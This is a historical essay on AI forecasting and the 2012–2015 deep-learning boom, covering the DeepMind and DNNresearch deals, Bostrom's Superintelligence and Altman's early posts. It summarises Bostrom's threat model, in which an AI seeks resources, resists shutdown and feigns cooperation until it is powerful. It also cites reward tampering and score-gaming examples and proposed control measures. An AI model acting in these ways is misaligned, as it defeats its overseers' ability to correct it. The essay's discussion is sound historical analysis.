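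Experts have also fairly often underestimated the pace of AI progress, at least for work done on a computer. In 2016, researchers expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. It took nine years. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human score was 90. More recently, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best score on a test of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against the previous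 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress. Forecasts about robots are the main exception. The 2016 respondents expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could by then.

### Karpathy, Legg and Amodei

Average forecasts don't show what the people paying closest attention thought. One of them was Andrej Karpathy, who later set the human score on ImageNet. In October 2012, the month of the Florence workshop, he published a blog post arguing that AI was still very far away. He illustrated this with a photograph of Barack Obama pressing his foot on a scale while a man in front of him, unaware, tries to weigh himself.

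Karpathy wrote that to see why the picture is funny, you have to recognise the scale, know that a foot pressing on it raises the reading, notice that the man cannot see the foot, and guess that the number will confuse him. You also have to understand why the people in the background are smiling. A program that labelled everything in the picture correctly would have done almost none of this. Karpathy did not know how to begin writing a program that could, and he suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world.

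Karpathy described well what AlexNet lacked in 2012. But by 2023, models trained on text and images could explain visual jokes without having a body. (The Obama photograph is now a poor test, since many explanations of it are online.) Karpathy was right that nobody knew how to get from labelling images to understanding a scene, but this was weaker evidence than he thought about how long it would take to find a way.

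Legg was much more optimistic, and for different reasons. In his 2011 interview on LessWrong, he gave 2028 as his date for human-level AI, with a 10% chance by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050. On his blog at the end of that year, months before AlexNet, he left his forecast unchanged and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Legg later recalled that he had reasoned from the growth of computing power and data, which he expected to continue for decades and to benefit any learning method that could use them.

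Proto-AGI came slightly later than he predicted. In May 2022, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, describe images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. His 2028 date has not yet arrived. It looked out of line with the surveys of 2013 and 2016, but it is now close to the median of 2030 from the exercise described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The participants in that exercise volunteered, however, and probably follow AI more closely than most people.

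Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, is a better example of someone who changed his mind because of deep learning. He joined Baidu's California laboratory in late 2014 to work on speech recognition. In interviews in 2023 and 2024, he recalled noticing that the networks kept improving whenever he made them larger, gave them more data or trained them longer. At first he wondered whether this was specific to speech, and he became convinced it was general only after seeing results with language models a few years later.

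The part about speech is easy to check. The paper on Baidu's Deep Speech 2 system, which Amodei and his colleagues published in December 2015, measured how the word error rate depended on the amount of training speech. Each tenfold increase in data cut errors by about 40%:

error(10N) ≈ 0.6 × error(N)

A system with an error rate of 20% after 100 hours of speech would thus reach about 12% after 1,000 hours and 7% after 10,000. The AlexNet paper had no such measurement, which let researchers predict how much a larger dataset would help before paying for it. But the speech paper gives no date for human-level AI, and its error curve does not imply one. GiveWell's overview shows that Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, was already thinking about the consequences of very advanced AI in August 2015. He suggested that military competition might be among the most serious and least studied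 risks. By his own account, he became confident later that scale would produce very advanced AI.

### What the sceptics argued

In November 2012, after *The New York Times* ran a front-page story about deep learning, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *The New Yorker* that it was only one part of what an intelligent machine would need. He compared Hinton's work to a better ladder, which would not necessarily reach the moon. He said that deep learning networks had no way to represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, had no obvious way to draw logical inferences, and would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling".

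Supporters could reply that a network might learn to represent such things if its task required them. This was mostly hope in 2012, but it became more plausible in 2014, when translation networks learned much grammar that nobody had programmed. Marcus's specific claims look weak in 2026, because language models routinely reason about causes and family relations and write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. His general point is stronger. The best systems are not simply larger versions of AlexNet, since they also use search, program code and proof checkers, and 52% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll still thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

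Andrew Ng, who led Baidu's research while Amodei was there, objected more to worrying about the forecasts than to the forecasts themselves. In March 2015 he said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Since nobody had landed there yet, he argued, nobody could do anything useful about the problem.

Ng's argument works only if we can be nearly sure that advanced AI is far off, and his colleagues were not. Even the cautious respondents of 2016 gave, on average, a 10% chance of HLMI within about a decade. GiveWell argued in 2015 that it made sense to prepare because the date was very uncertain and the stakes were very high. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, later changed the analogy, saying the situation was more like planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. I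 think Russell had the better argument. In the October 2026 poll, 30% of researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible.

LeCun, whose own work had just succeeded, warned in 2013 that hype had already killed AI several times. That was a sensible reading of the AI winters, but it is little evidence of how hard the problem is. He also had a technical objection, which was that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world without anyone labelling it for them, while the networks of the time depended on labels. The *Nature* review he co-wrote in 2015 therefore forecast that unsupervised learning would become far more important. This happened within a few years, when other researchers developed language models that learn most of what they know by predicting the next word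 of ordinary text, which needs no labels. LeCun does not think this is enough, and has continued to argue that predicting text cannot give a machine a proper understanding of the physical world.

Rodney Brooks was the most sceptical, writing in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. He argued that people were confusing real progress on one aspect of AI with progress towards a machine that has intentions of its own. He gave fuller reasons in a 2018 essay on the origins of AI. Thousands of researchers had worked towards general intelligence for 62 years, and Brooks saw no reason to think the field had suddenly reached an inflection point. He noted that biologists knew every connection among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but still could not simulate much of its behaviour. He also pointed out that "deep" in "deep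 learning" refers to the number of layers in a network, "12 versus 3", and not to depth of understanding.

Brooks was right about the word "deep", although Microsoft's network had 152 layers by 2015. The worm is a good argument against copying brains, but nobody built the later systems that way. His argument from 62 years of effort is more serious, because most predictions of imminent AI in that time had been wrong. But it treats all those years as attempts at the same thing. Researchers in 1970 or 1990 could not have trained AlexNet however hard they tried, because they lacked the computers and the photographs. Brooks told journalists not to come back in ten years and ask where the promised AGI was. Those ten years end in 2028, the same year as in Legg's forecast.

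## Companies hire the researchers, and a debate about risk begins, 2012 to 2015

Networks that recognised speech and photographs were already useful to technology companies, and very few people knew how to train them well. Within two years of AlexNet, Google, Facebook and Baidu had hired many of those people. In the same years, a small group of philosophers, scientists and investors persuaded a much larger audience that advanced AI might be dangerous, and some of the newly hired researchers agreed.

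### The auction of DNNresearch

Baidu, the Chinese search company, made the first offer. Yu Kai, an AI researcher who had recently joined Baidu, had met Hinton at a conference and paid particular attention to AlexNet. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, report that Baidu offered Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever $12 million to join the company in Beijing. Hinton turned it down, but he realised he had no idea how much companies would pay to hire the three of them. After consulting lawyers, he decided to find out by holding an auction.

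The three researchers set up a company, DNNresearch, to have something to sell. It had no products and no staff apart from its founders. According to a review of Metz's book *Genius Makers* in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*, the auction took place at the NIPS conference in December 2012, and the bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind, then two years old, soon dropped out. Microsoft quit when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million, and quit again. Google and Baidu were still bidding at $44 million, but the researchers preferred Google and ended the auction there.

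Hinton had already worked at the company as what he jokingly calls a "64-year-old intern", according to *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025). His supervisor was Dean, one of the engineers behind the cat experiment.

The sale became public on 12 March 2013, but the price was not disclosed. The University of Toronto said in *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) that Krizhevsky and Sutskever would move to Google, while Hinton would divide his time between the company and his professorship. Google also agreed to support his graduate students, and had recently given his group $600,000.

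The price was nearly $15 million per person, which astonished people in a field that had been neglected four years earlier. But it is poor evidence that Google expected human-level AI soon. Google's revenue in 2012 was about $50 billion, so it took in $44 million roughly every eight hours, and a slightly better speech recogniser or image search could easily justify the expense.

### Facebook and Baidu open laboratories

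In December 2013 LeCun announced that he would direct Facebook's new AI laboratory, with groups in California, New York and London. He kept his professorship at New York University. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, attended that month's NIPS conference, where DeepMind was presenting its Atari program at a workshop.

After losing the auction, Baidu set up an Institute of Deep Learning in Beijing in early 2013, led by Yu. In May 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep learning project and worked on the cat experiment. Ng ran Baidu's research from a new laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, a few miles from Google's headquarters.

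### Google buys DeepMind

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, the auction changed his mind, because companies that would pay $44 million for three researchers could also hire away his own. By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind.

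The founders insisted on two conditions. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would have to oversee any AGI it built. Facebook offered more money than Google but would not accept the conditions. Hassabis has told Fortune that he turned down Facebook's higher offer, and that he told Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, that DeepMind might become the most important acquisition in Google's history. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis says he chose Google for a more practical reason, that it could credibly promise enough compute. The two explanations are compatible, since a laboratory trying to build AGI would want both the computers and some say over how its owner used the results.

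Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014 but not the price, and early reports disagreed. The technology site Re/code, quoted in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014), put it at $400 million and described the deal as led by Page and largely a way to acquire talent. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported more than $500 million, and *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, from the news agency AFP (2014), gave $400 million to $500 million. The usual figure now is $650 million, which Metz and colleagues give. That was about £400 million at the time, so some of the disagreement may have come from confusing pounds with dollars.

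Most business reporters did not treat the purchase as a step towards human-level AI. In *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, Kopytoff (2014) explained it as a way to predict what people wanted before they searched for it, such as hockey scores or new boots. In *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, Hustad counted it as Google's ninth robotics-oriented acquisition in a little over a year. These were reasonable guesses about how Google would use the technology, but DeepMind's founders had been trying to build AGI from the start, and had asked for the ethics board because they thought they might succeed. Google did not publish the names of the board's members.

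### Where the researchers worked by the end of 2014

| Researchers | Known for | Earlier | End of 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever | AlexNet | University of Toronto | Google (Hinton part-time) |
| Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | DeepMind's Atari program | Independent start-up | Google |
| LeCun | Convolutional networks | New York University | Facebook, and still at the university |
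| Ng | Google's cat experiment | Stanford and Google | Baidu |
| Bengio | Neural networks for language | University of Montreal | University of Montreal |
| Schmidhuber | The Lugano contest wins | Lugano | Lugano |

Google continued hiring after it bought DeepMind. In October 2014 it acquired two Oxford start-ups and gained Karen Simonyan, who had built the 19-layer network that came second to Google's own entry in that year's ImageNet challenge.

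Universities could still afford the machines, since AlexNet had needed two graphics cards and Sutskever's translation networks needed eight. But they could not match the companies' pay or the prospect of much more compute later. The companies let their researchers publish, so students in Montreal or Lugano could read about new methods within months. But executives at a few companies now decided what the best-known groups worked on and what happened to the results. Google employed the people behind AlexNet, the Atari program and the first good translations by neural networks alone, and no other company came close. In April 2026, Musk testified that Google in 2015 had all the money, computers and talent for AI and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He exaggerated, since Facebook, Microsoft and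 Baidu all had strong groups.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had polled AI researchers with Müller, published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field, including science, planning and persuasion. He argued that people might build one and lose control of it.

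He began with capability. A machine that matches people at intellectual work can also do AI research, so it can help to improve itself. Bostrom described the speed of this with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is. Once the system does most of this work itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady rate. Bostrom thought the rise from human level to far beyond it could be very fast, but nobody had a good way to measure recalcitrance in advance.

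Bostrom then argued that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine share human values. In his best-known example, an AI at a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. In another, an AI has to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the Solar System into a computer to do so. Each machine pursues exactly the goal its makers programmed, which leaves out almost everything they cared about. As GiveWell pointed out in its 2015 overview, neither machine misunderstands what its makers would have wanted.

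Making paperclips and proving theorems are unrelated goals, but more matter and energy would help a machine achieve either one. The machine would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could not pursue its goal while off. Bostrom therefore expected that many different goals would lead a capable system to seek resources and protect itself.

People would then lose control. A weak system that understood its situation would do best to cooperate until it was strong enough to act on its own, so its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. By the time its makers noticed the problem, they might be unable to correct it. Bostrom concluded that the makers would have to get its goals right before it became that capable.

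GiveWell found the argument speculative but plausible, and offered some support from evolution. Humans separated from their hominid ancestors quite recently, so the gain in intelligence may have been small on some absolute scale. Yet it let humans reshape the planet and left many other species dependent on human decisions. Humans did this mostly by competing for resources rather than out of malice.

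It also listed good objections. Losing control in this way requires a system with very broad abilities, and narrower systems that only read papers and propose experiments might transform the world first. Losing control also requires an agent, a system that chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring them, whereas people might build advanced tools that answer questions without acting. A machine might even satisfy its goal by tampering with itself to set its reward to the maximum. Progress might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

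That last objection matters because the claim that people get only one chance depends on a fast rise in capability, or on a machine that hides its intentions very well. If the rise were slow and machines didn't hide their intentions, engineers could learn from failures, as they do with aeroplanes. The argument about goals holds at any speed, since a badly specified goal causes trouble whether the system becomes capable in a week or in thirty years. Many critics in 2015 ignored the question of speed and argued against the idea of conscious robots that hate people, which Bostrom had not predicted. GiveWell agreed with Stuart Russell that such critics missed the strongest form of the argument.

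### Why the argument found a new audience

Versions of this argument were decades old. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, had been writing about the danger online since around 2000. He also introduced Hassabis to Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, according to Metz and colleagues.

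In his book, Bostrom considered several routes to superintelligence, including detailed simulations of human brains. His reasoning about goals applies to all of them, so it does not depend on deep learning or on AlexNet's win in 2012.

Readers might have paid it less attention, though. DeepMind's Atari program had found the tunnelling trick in Breakout, a harmless example of a machine raising its score in a way its makers had not specified. Nobody had a comparable score for human welfare, and GiveWell noted that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals. The purchase of DeepMind also made the subject harder to dismiss, because a large company had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a team that said it was building AGI and had asked for protection against its misuse.

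The evidence that deep learning in particular caused the new interest is circumstantial. In spring 2014, Stephen Hawking, Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article warning that AI might be the last great event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. Their examples of recent progress were driverless cars, the assistants on mobile phones, and an IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without relying on deep learning. I think the general impression that AI had started to work mattered more than any one method.

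Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". News outlets were still repeating that phrase the following January, as in socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015). Altman also praised the book in a February 2015 essay.

### The Puerto Rico conference

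From 2 to 5 January 2015, about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark and others had founded the year before, organised the meeting, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped to pay for it. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes sessions on employment and law. Hassabis spoke in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. Bostrom and Musk spoke in another, on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, with Legg and Yudkowsky on the panel. The organisers barred journalists and forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission, so there is no public record of what Musk or Hassabis said.

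Four of the eleven members of the scientific committee worked at Google: Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Peter Norvig, its director of research. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) describe DeepMind as Google's largest European acquisition so far. Sutskever also attended, eleven months before he and Musk helped to found OpenAI.

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio do not appear in the group photograph, but all three signed the open letter that the institute published about a week later. The letter called for more research aimed at "ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". Loss of control was only one of many research topics in an accompanying document, which also listed legal liability for driverless cars, the labour market and autonomous weapons.

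Almost any AI researcher could agree with this wording, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer feared superintelligence. GiveWell said in 2015 that it did not know to what extent the signers saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control. The letter probably mattered more for the reputation of research on AI's dangers. A few years earlier, Legg had seen job applicants recoil when he mentioned the dangers of AGI. Now a young researcher who wanted to study them could point to a letter signed by the field's best-known researchers.

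On 15 January, Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in a statement, adding that he agreed with them (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). Most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics and law, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk that Musk advised.

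The institute offered about $6 million in the first round, and nearly 300 teams and individuals applied. Open Philanthropy, a funding project that had grown out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because there were more strong proposals than Musk's money could cover, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Together, Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for 37 projects, at an average of just under $200,000 each. The whole round cost about a sixth of what Google had paid for DNNresearch.

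Several projects, including work at Berkeley and Oxford, tried to get AI systems to learn what people want by watching what they do. This addressed Bostrom's problem fairly directly, since a system that learns human preferences would not need a programmer to write them all down. Other projects studied how an AI system could explain its decisions, how people could keep meaningful control of weapons, and how to share the economic benefits of AI.

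Deep learning was under-represented among the winners, even though its success had helped to create the interest. Open Philanthropy thought the application process might partly explain this. Finalists heard that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals, perhaps because the money was not worth the paperwork. Researchers who could train large networks could also earn much more elsewhere by then. The round was the first to offer mainstream academics money specifically for work on the risks of AI. Amodei, still at Baidu, helped to review the applications.

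### Musk, Hassabis and Page

Musk first took the danger seriously in 2012, after talking to Hassabis. They met at a conference held by Thiel's Founders Fund, which had invested in both DeepMind and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory, where Musk told him over lunch that a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, writes that Musk said nothing for almost a minute and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. Until then, he had avoided investing in companies he did not run.

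So Musk learned about the danger from someone who was trying to build the technology. DeepMind's founders saw no contradiction in this. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the benefits would be huge and that the aim was to reduce the harms, not to stop the work. Their reasoning depends on careful people being able to stay ahead and in charge, and the sale to Google put in doubt whether they could stay in charge.

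A few weeks after that lunch, Musk described DeepMind to Page, an old friend at whose house he often stayed. He may have helped bring about the purchase he later tried to prevent. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google was about to buy the company, he and Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, tried to raise money for a rival bid. At a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a video call with Hassabis. Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", but he and Nosek failed to stop the sale.

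Musk and Page disagreed about what would happen if machines overtook people. Page thought it would be the next stage of evolution and asked why a conscious machine should be worth less than a conscious human. He called Musk a "specieist", someone who prefers his own species, and Musk replied that he was in favour of humans. Page's question is fair, but it does not address Bostrom's concern, because a machine that fills the universe with paperclips might not be conscious or value anything that Page valued.

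The sources put this quarrel in different years. Isaacson places it at a birthday party for Musk in California's Napa Valley, and so do Metz and colleagues, but they name parties two years apart:

| Source | Date of the quarrel | Basis or context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isaacson | 2013 | Musk's biographer; places it before the DeepMind sale |
| Metz and colleagues | July 2015 | Reporting that included two guests at the party, Musk's 44th birthday |
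| Musk's testimony, April 2026 | 2015 | Under oath; reported only as a meeting with Page |

Fortune (2023) follows Isaacson's date. It also reports that Page said in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, which suggests that they had not yet fallen out badly. Musk's testimony, reported by Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, gives the same year as Metz and colleagues, although he was recalling a conversation from more than ten years before. The two men may well have had the argument more than once. I think 2015 is more likely for the scene with the insult, but Musk's call to Hassabis shows that he distrusted Page on AI by the end of 2013. The date matters because Altman first wrote to Musk about a new AI laboratory in May 2015, before the July party.

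DeepMind's promised ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, in a conference room at SpaceX. Isaacson, who calls it a safety council, names Musk, Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman among those present. The board was hardly independent, since Page and Schmidt ran the company it was supposed to oversee. Musk decided the board was worthless, and it never met again.

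Isaacson writes that Musk then began hosting dinners about how to counter Google and asked President Obama to regulate AI. But Musk met Obama in May 2015, three months before the date Metz and colleagues give for the board's meeting. If both dates are right, Musk was looking for other ways to limit the danger before the board met.

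## How people at Y Combinator came to take AGI seriously, 2012 to 2015

Altman had been running Y Combinator (YC), a startup investor best known for funding websites and apps, for about a year when he wrote to Musk in May 2015 about starting an AI laboratory. Greg Brockman, who would organise the laboratory with him, was leaving the payments company Stripe and did not yet know how deep learning worked. Both men thought that human-level AI was possible and that someone should build it safely, but neither wrote that it was close.

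### Y Combinator and its new president

YC gives new companies a small investment in exchange for shares, then advises their founders for three months alongside other founders. Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, started it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2005 with Jessica Livingston, Trevor Blackwell and Robert Morris. The first group of eight companies included Loopt, a phone app for sharing locations, which Altman was building as a Stanford sophomore. He gave up an internship at Goldman Sachs to take part. On The Social Radars, a podcast that Livingston hosts with YC's lawyer Carolynn Levy, he recalled expecting that Loopt would fail and that he would go back to university after a fun summer.

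Loopt lasted seven years before another company bought it. Altman became a part-time partner at YC in 2011, and Graham and Livingston asked him to take over as president in 2014. He was reluctant because he did not want to be an investor. He told Stratechery that Graham won him over by arguing that running YC was more like running a company than investing. The job put him in a good position to start something, because YC was soon funding hundreds of companies a year and the founders it had funded, who numbered more than 3,000 by 2016, were used to helping one another.

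Altman's first big project was to fund more "hard tech". In *Hard Tech Startups*, Altman (2016) defined a hard tech startup as one where it is doubtful that the technology can be built at all. YC had already begun to look beyond software. In *The Hardware Renaissance*, Graham had told founders that YC was especially interested in hardware, and his acknowledgments included Altman and Blackwell. But according to Fortune (2015), hardware companies were still a distinct minority at YC in the summer of 2014, partly because most of its partners came from internet and software companies and funded what they knew.

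Altman went looking for the companies he wanted. Livingston remembers that YC's founders hardly ever did this, since they could barely keep up with the applications. To find a fusion company, Altman visited all four private ones he knew of, probably just those in the United States. He liked Helion best and recruited it for the summer of 2014.

YC publishes "requests for startups", lists of problems it wants founders to work on. In *New RFS*, Altman also asked for companies based on scientific or technological breakthroughs. He argued that governments had mostly stopped paying for such work, while technology now let a small company do what had once taken a nation's resources. YC could wait indefinitely for a return and was not scared off by companies that might need a billion dollars. He also thought YC's usual advice would help, because ambitious founders often start with a project that is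 far too big. When the nuclear reactor company Oklo joined, for example, it was considering several markets at once, and YC told it to pick one.

AI came second on Altman's list of eleven fields, after energy, but he gave it only three sentences. He wrote that too few smart people were working on it, given its potential impact, and that it might be one of the dividing lines in the history of technology. He asked for nothing specific in AI, whereas in energy he had asked for sources cheaper than the existing ones and batteries ten times as good. He added that most of YC's companies would still be internet and mobile companies. When YC updated its requests that autumn, Altman (2014) reminded readers in *New Requests for Startups* that it would happily fund ideas unrelated to the list.

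Altman told Stratechery that he had really wanted to find AGI projects to fund, as he had with fusion. Apart from DeepMind, which Google had bought by then, he found one or two. He talked to them, but YC ended up starting a project of its own.

### "Likely won't work"

In his 2014 blog post *AI*, Altman described being asked at lunch which technology trend people were probably ignoring. He had answered "artificial intelligence" without much thought, and he wrote the post to work out whether he had been right.

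Altman wrote that AI "likely won't work", though he said the same was true of any new technology. But he thought AGI might work, and that if it did, it would be the biggest development in technology ever. Startup investors often reason this way, because most startups fail, but an investor who backs enough of them can still do very well if one becomes enormous. Altman thought people had become too pessimistic because AI had disappointed them for so long. He wrote that computer science professors mentioned AI with a smirk and assumed that neural networks would fail again because they had failed before.

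The main reason Altman gave for optimism was Andrew Ng's belief that all learning might come from a single algorithm, since the part of the brain that processes sound can also learn to process sight. If researchers found that algorithm, a program could learn almost anything. But Altman immediately added that understanding how single neurons work may not help us much in understanding 100 billion of them together. A friend of his compared the task to reverse engineering an Intel processor when all you know is how a transistor works.

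Altman was most puzzled by how a program could ever decide what it wanted to do, or care about writing a novel. He thought this sort of creativity would probably emerge from learning in a way nobody could foresee. If it never did, computers would do the work and people would do the thinking, which was the most positive outcome he could imagine. In 2023 he said creativity had been easier for AI than people had thought, and Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, counted Altman among those people.

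He wondered in the post whether people should want conscious machines at all, but he did not suggest that AI might kill anyone.

### "Machine intelligence"

A year later Altman thought AI might kill everyone. By then he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he called the best thing he had seen on the subject. He was also losing patience with people who dismissed the risk. In *Technology predictions*, he collected famous bad forecasts, such as Einstein's 1932 remark that there was no sign nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. He ended with one he wrote himself, that superhuman machine intelligence was "prima facie ridiculous", and attributed it to "many otherwise smart people, 2015".

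Altman made his own case in early 2015 in two blog posts called "Machine intelligence". He began the first by calling the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills, were more certain to happen but would probably leave survivors.

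His explanation of the danger is mostly Bostrom's argument about resources, with an everyday comparison. He wrote that we wash our hands because bacteria get in our way, not because we wish them ill. He also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI lab, where he had learned that programs designed to raise a score, which he called a fitness function, often do so in ways nobody predicted. Levy remembers him telling her, in about 2016, that a simulated robot arm at OpenAI had learned to tilt the table when it was losing a game.

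Altman was much less definite about timing. He wrote that SMI was "probably still somewhat far away" and that most people in the field felt it was many years off. But he thought it was hard to have a strong opinion on whether it would take ten years or a hundred, and he gave several reasons.

He started with the speed of progress, which he called a "double exponential", because programs and computers were both improving exponentially and self-improving software would do so too. The mathematics does not work as he described it. If programs get twice as good every year and computers get twice as fast, the combination improves fourfold every year, which is an ordinary exponential. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself keeps rising exponentially:

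| Years | Two doublings combined, 4^t | Double exponential, 2^(2^t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 |
| 4 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,294,967,296 |

Self-improving software could produce the right-hand column, but only if each improvement shortened the time to the next one by enough. That depends on what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the next improvement. Altman thought progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", or might be so gradual that people barely noticed.

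Altman also complained that people redefine intelligence whenever a program gets good at something, as they had with chess and *Jeopardy!*, and so never see any progress. This is fair, but his own measure of progress was not much better, because the forty-year advance he cited, from Pong to virtual reality, is mostly progress in graphics. He seems to have noticed this, because he went on to concede that those forty years had brought little progress on the parts of intelligence that seem really hard, such as learning and creativity, and that search with a lot of computing power had simply worked better than expected.

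Altman argued in the post that creativity, and everything else we call intelligence, might emerge from a small number of algorithms running with a lot of compute. Human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but can do very different things, so he thought a small change might matter a great deal. He remembered his undergraduate adviser being excited about AI again because brain research suggested there might be only one algorithm to find. Altman concluded that "we could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away," since nobody understood human intelligence.

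That sentence as a whole is a statement of ignorance, and it fits well enough with "somewhat far away", but it sounds like a forecast when people quote only the second half. Even if we were one algorithm away, we would not know much about the date, since researchers might find the algorithm next year or in 2100. Altman's argument supports a wide range of dates, with some probability on the early ones. He accused people of "sloppy, dangerous thinking" if they agreed that SMI would be dangerous but were sure that it was impossible or very distant. He was right, because a small chance of an early arrival is enough to justify preparing. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars fails for the same reason.

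### Decades away, with a footnote

Altman had planned to write only the second post, on what to do, but people who read his drafts convinced him he first had to explain why anyone should worry. In the second post he wrote that SMI was "probably still decades away", which was close to the typical answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

A footnote tells readers how to make their own guess. For computing power, Altman suggested working out what it would take to simulate a brain with 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, if the average neuron fires five times a second. He left the calculation to the reader:

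100 trillion × 5 = 500 trillion signals per second

If each signal takes one multiplication and one addition, as in an artificial neural network, that is a million billion operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, could do about 34 times as many. Real synapses may well need far more than two operations per signal, so this doesn't show that the hardware was ready. But under Altman's assumptions, the hardware was fast enough by 2015 and the algorithm was still missing.

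In the footnote, he described two advances in algorithms that had impressed him. Neural networks could write captions for photographs of complicated scenes, and reinforcement learning programs could beat people at video games the programs had never seen. Both had done better than he expected, and he was always surprised at how unimpressed other people were. Unsupervised learning, which he thought was probably critical, was weaker, but many of the researchers he had talked to were optimistic about it.

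The main text of the post is about regulation. Altman wanted a new government agency to watch for groups that seemed to be training or using a significant machine intelligence, and to have companies periodically show it what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection and get human approval for every round of self-improvement. He doubted this would stop anything except accidents, because he thought people would always be the weak link. He wanted the first SMI to be built to harm nobody, detect any other SMI, and otherwise have no effect on the world. He admitted that nobody knew how to build such a machine, and he wanted research on it to start immediately.

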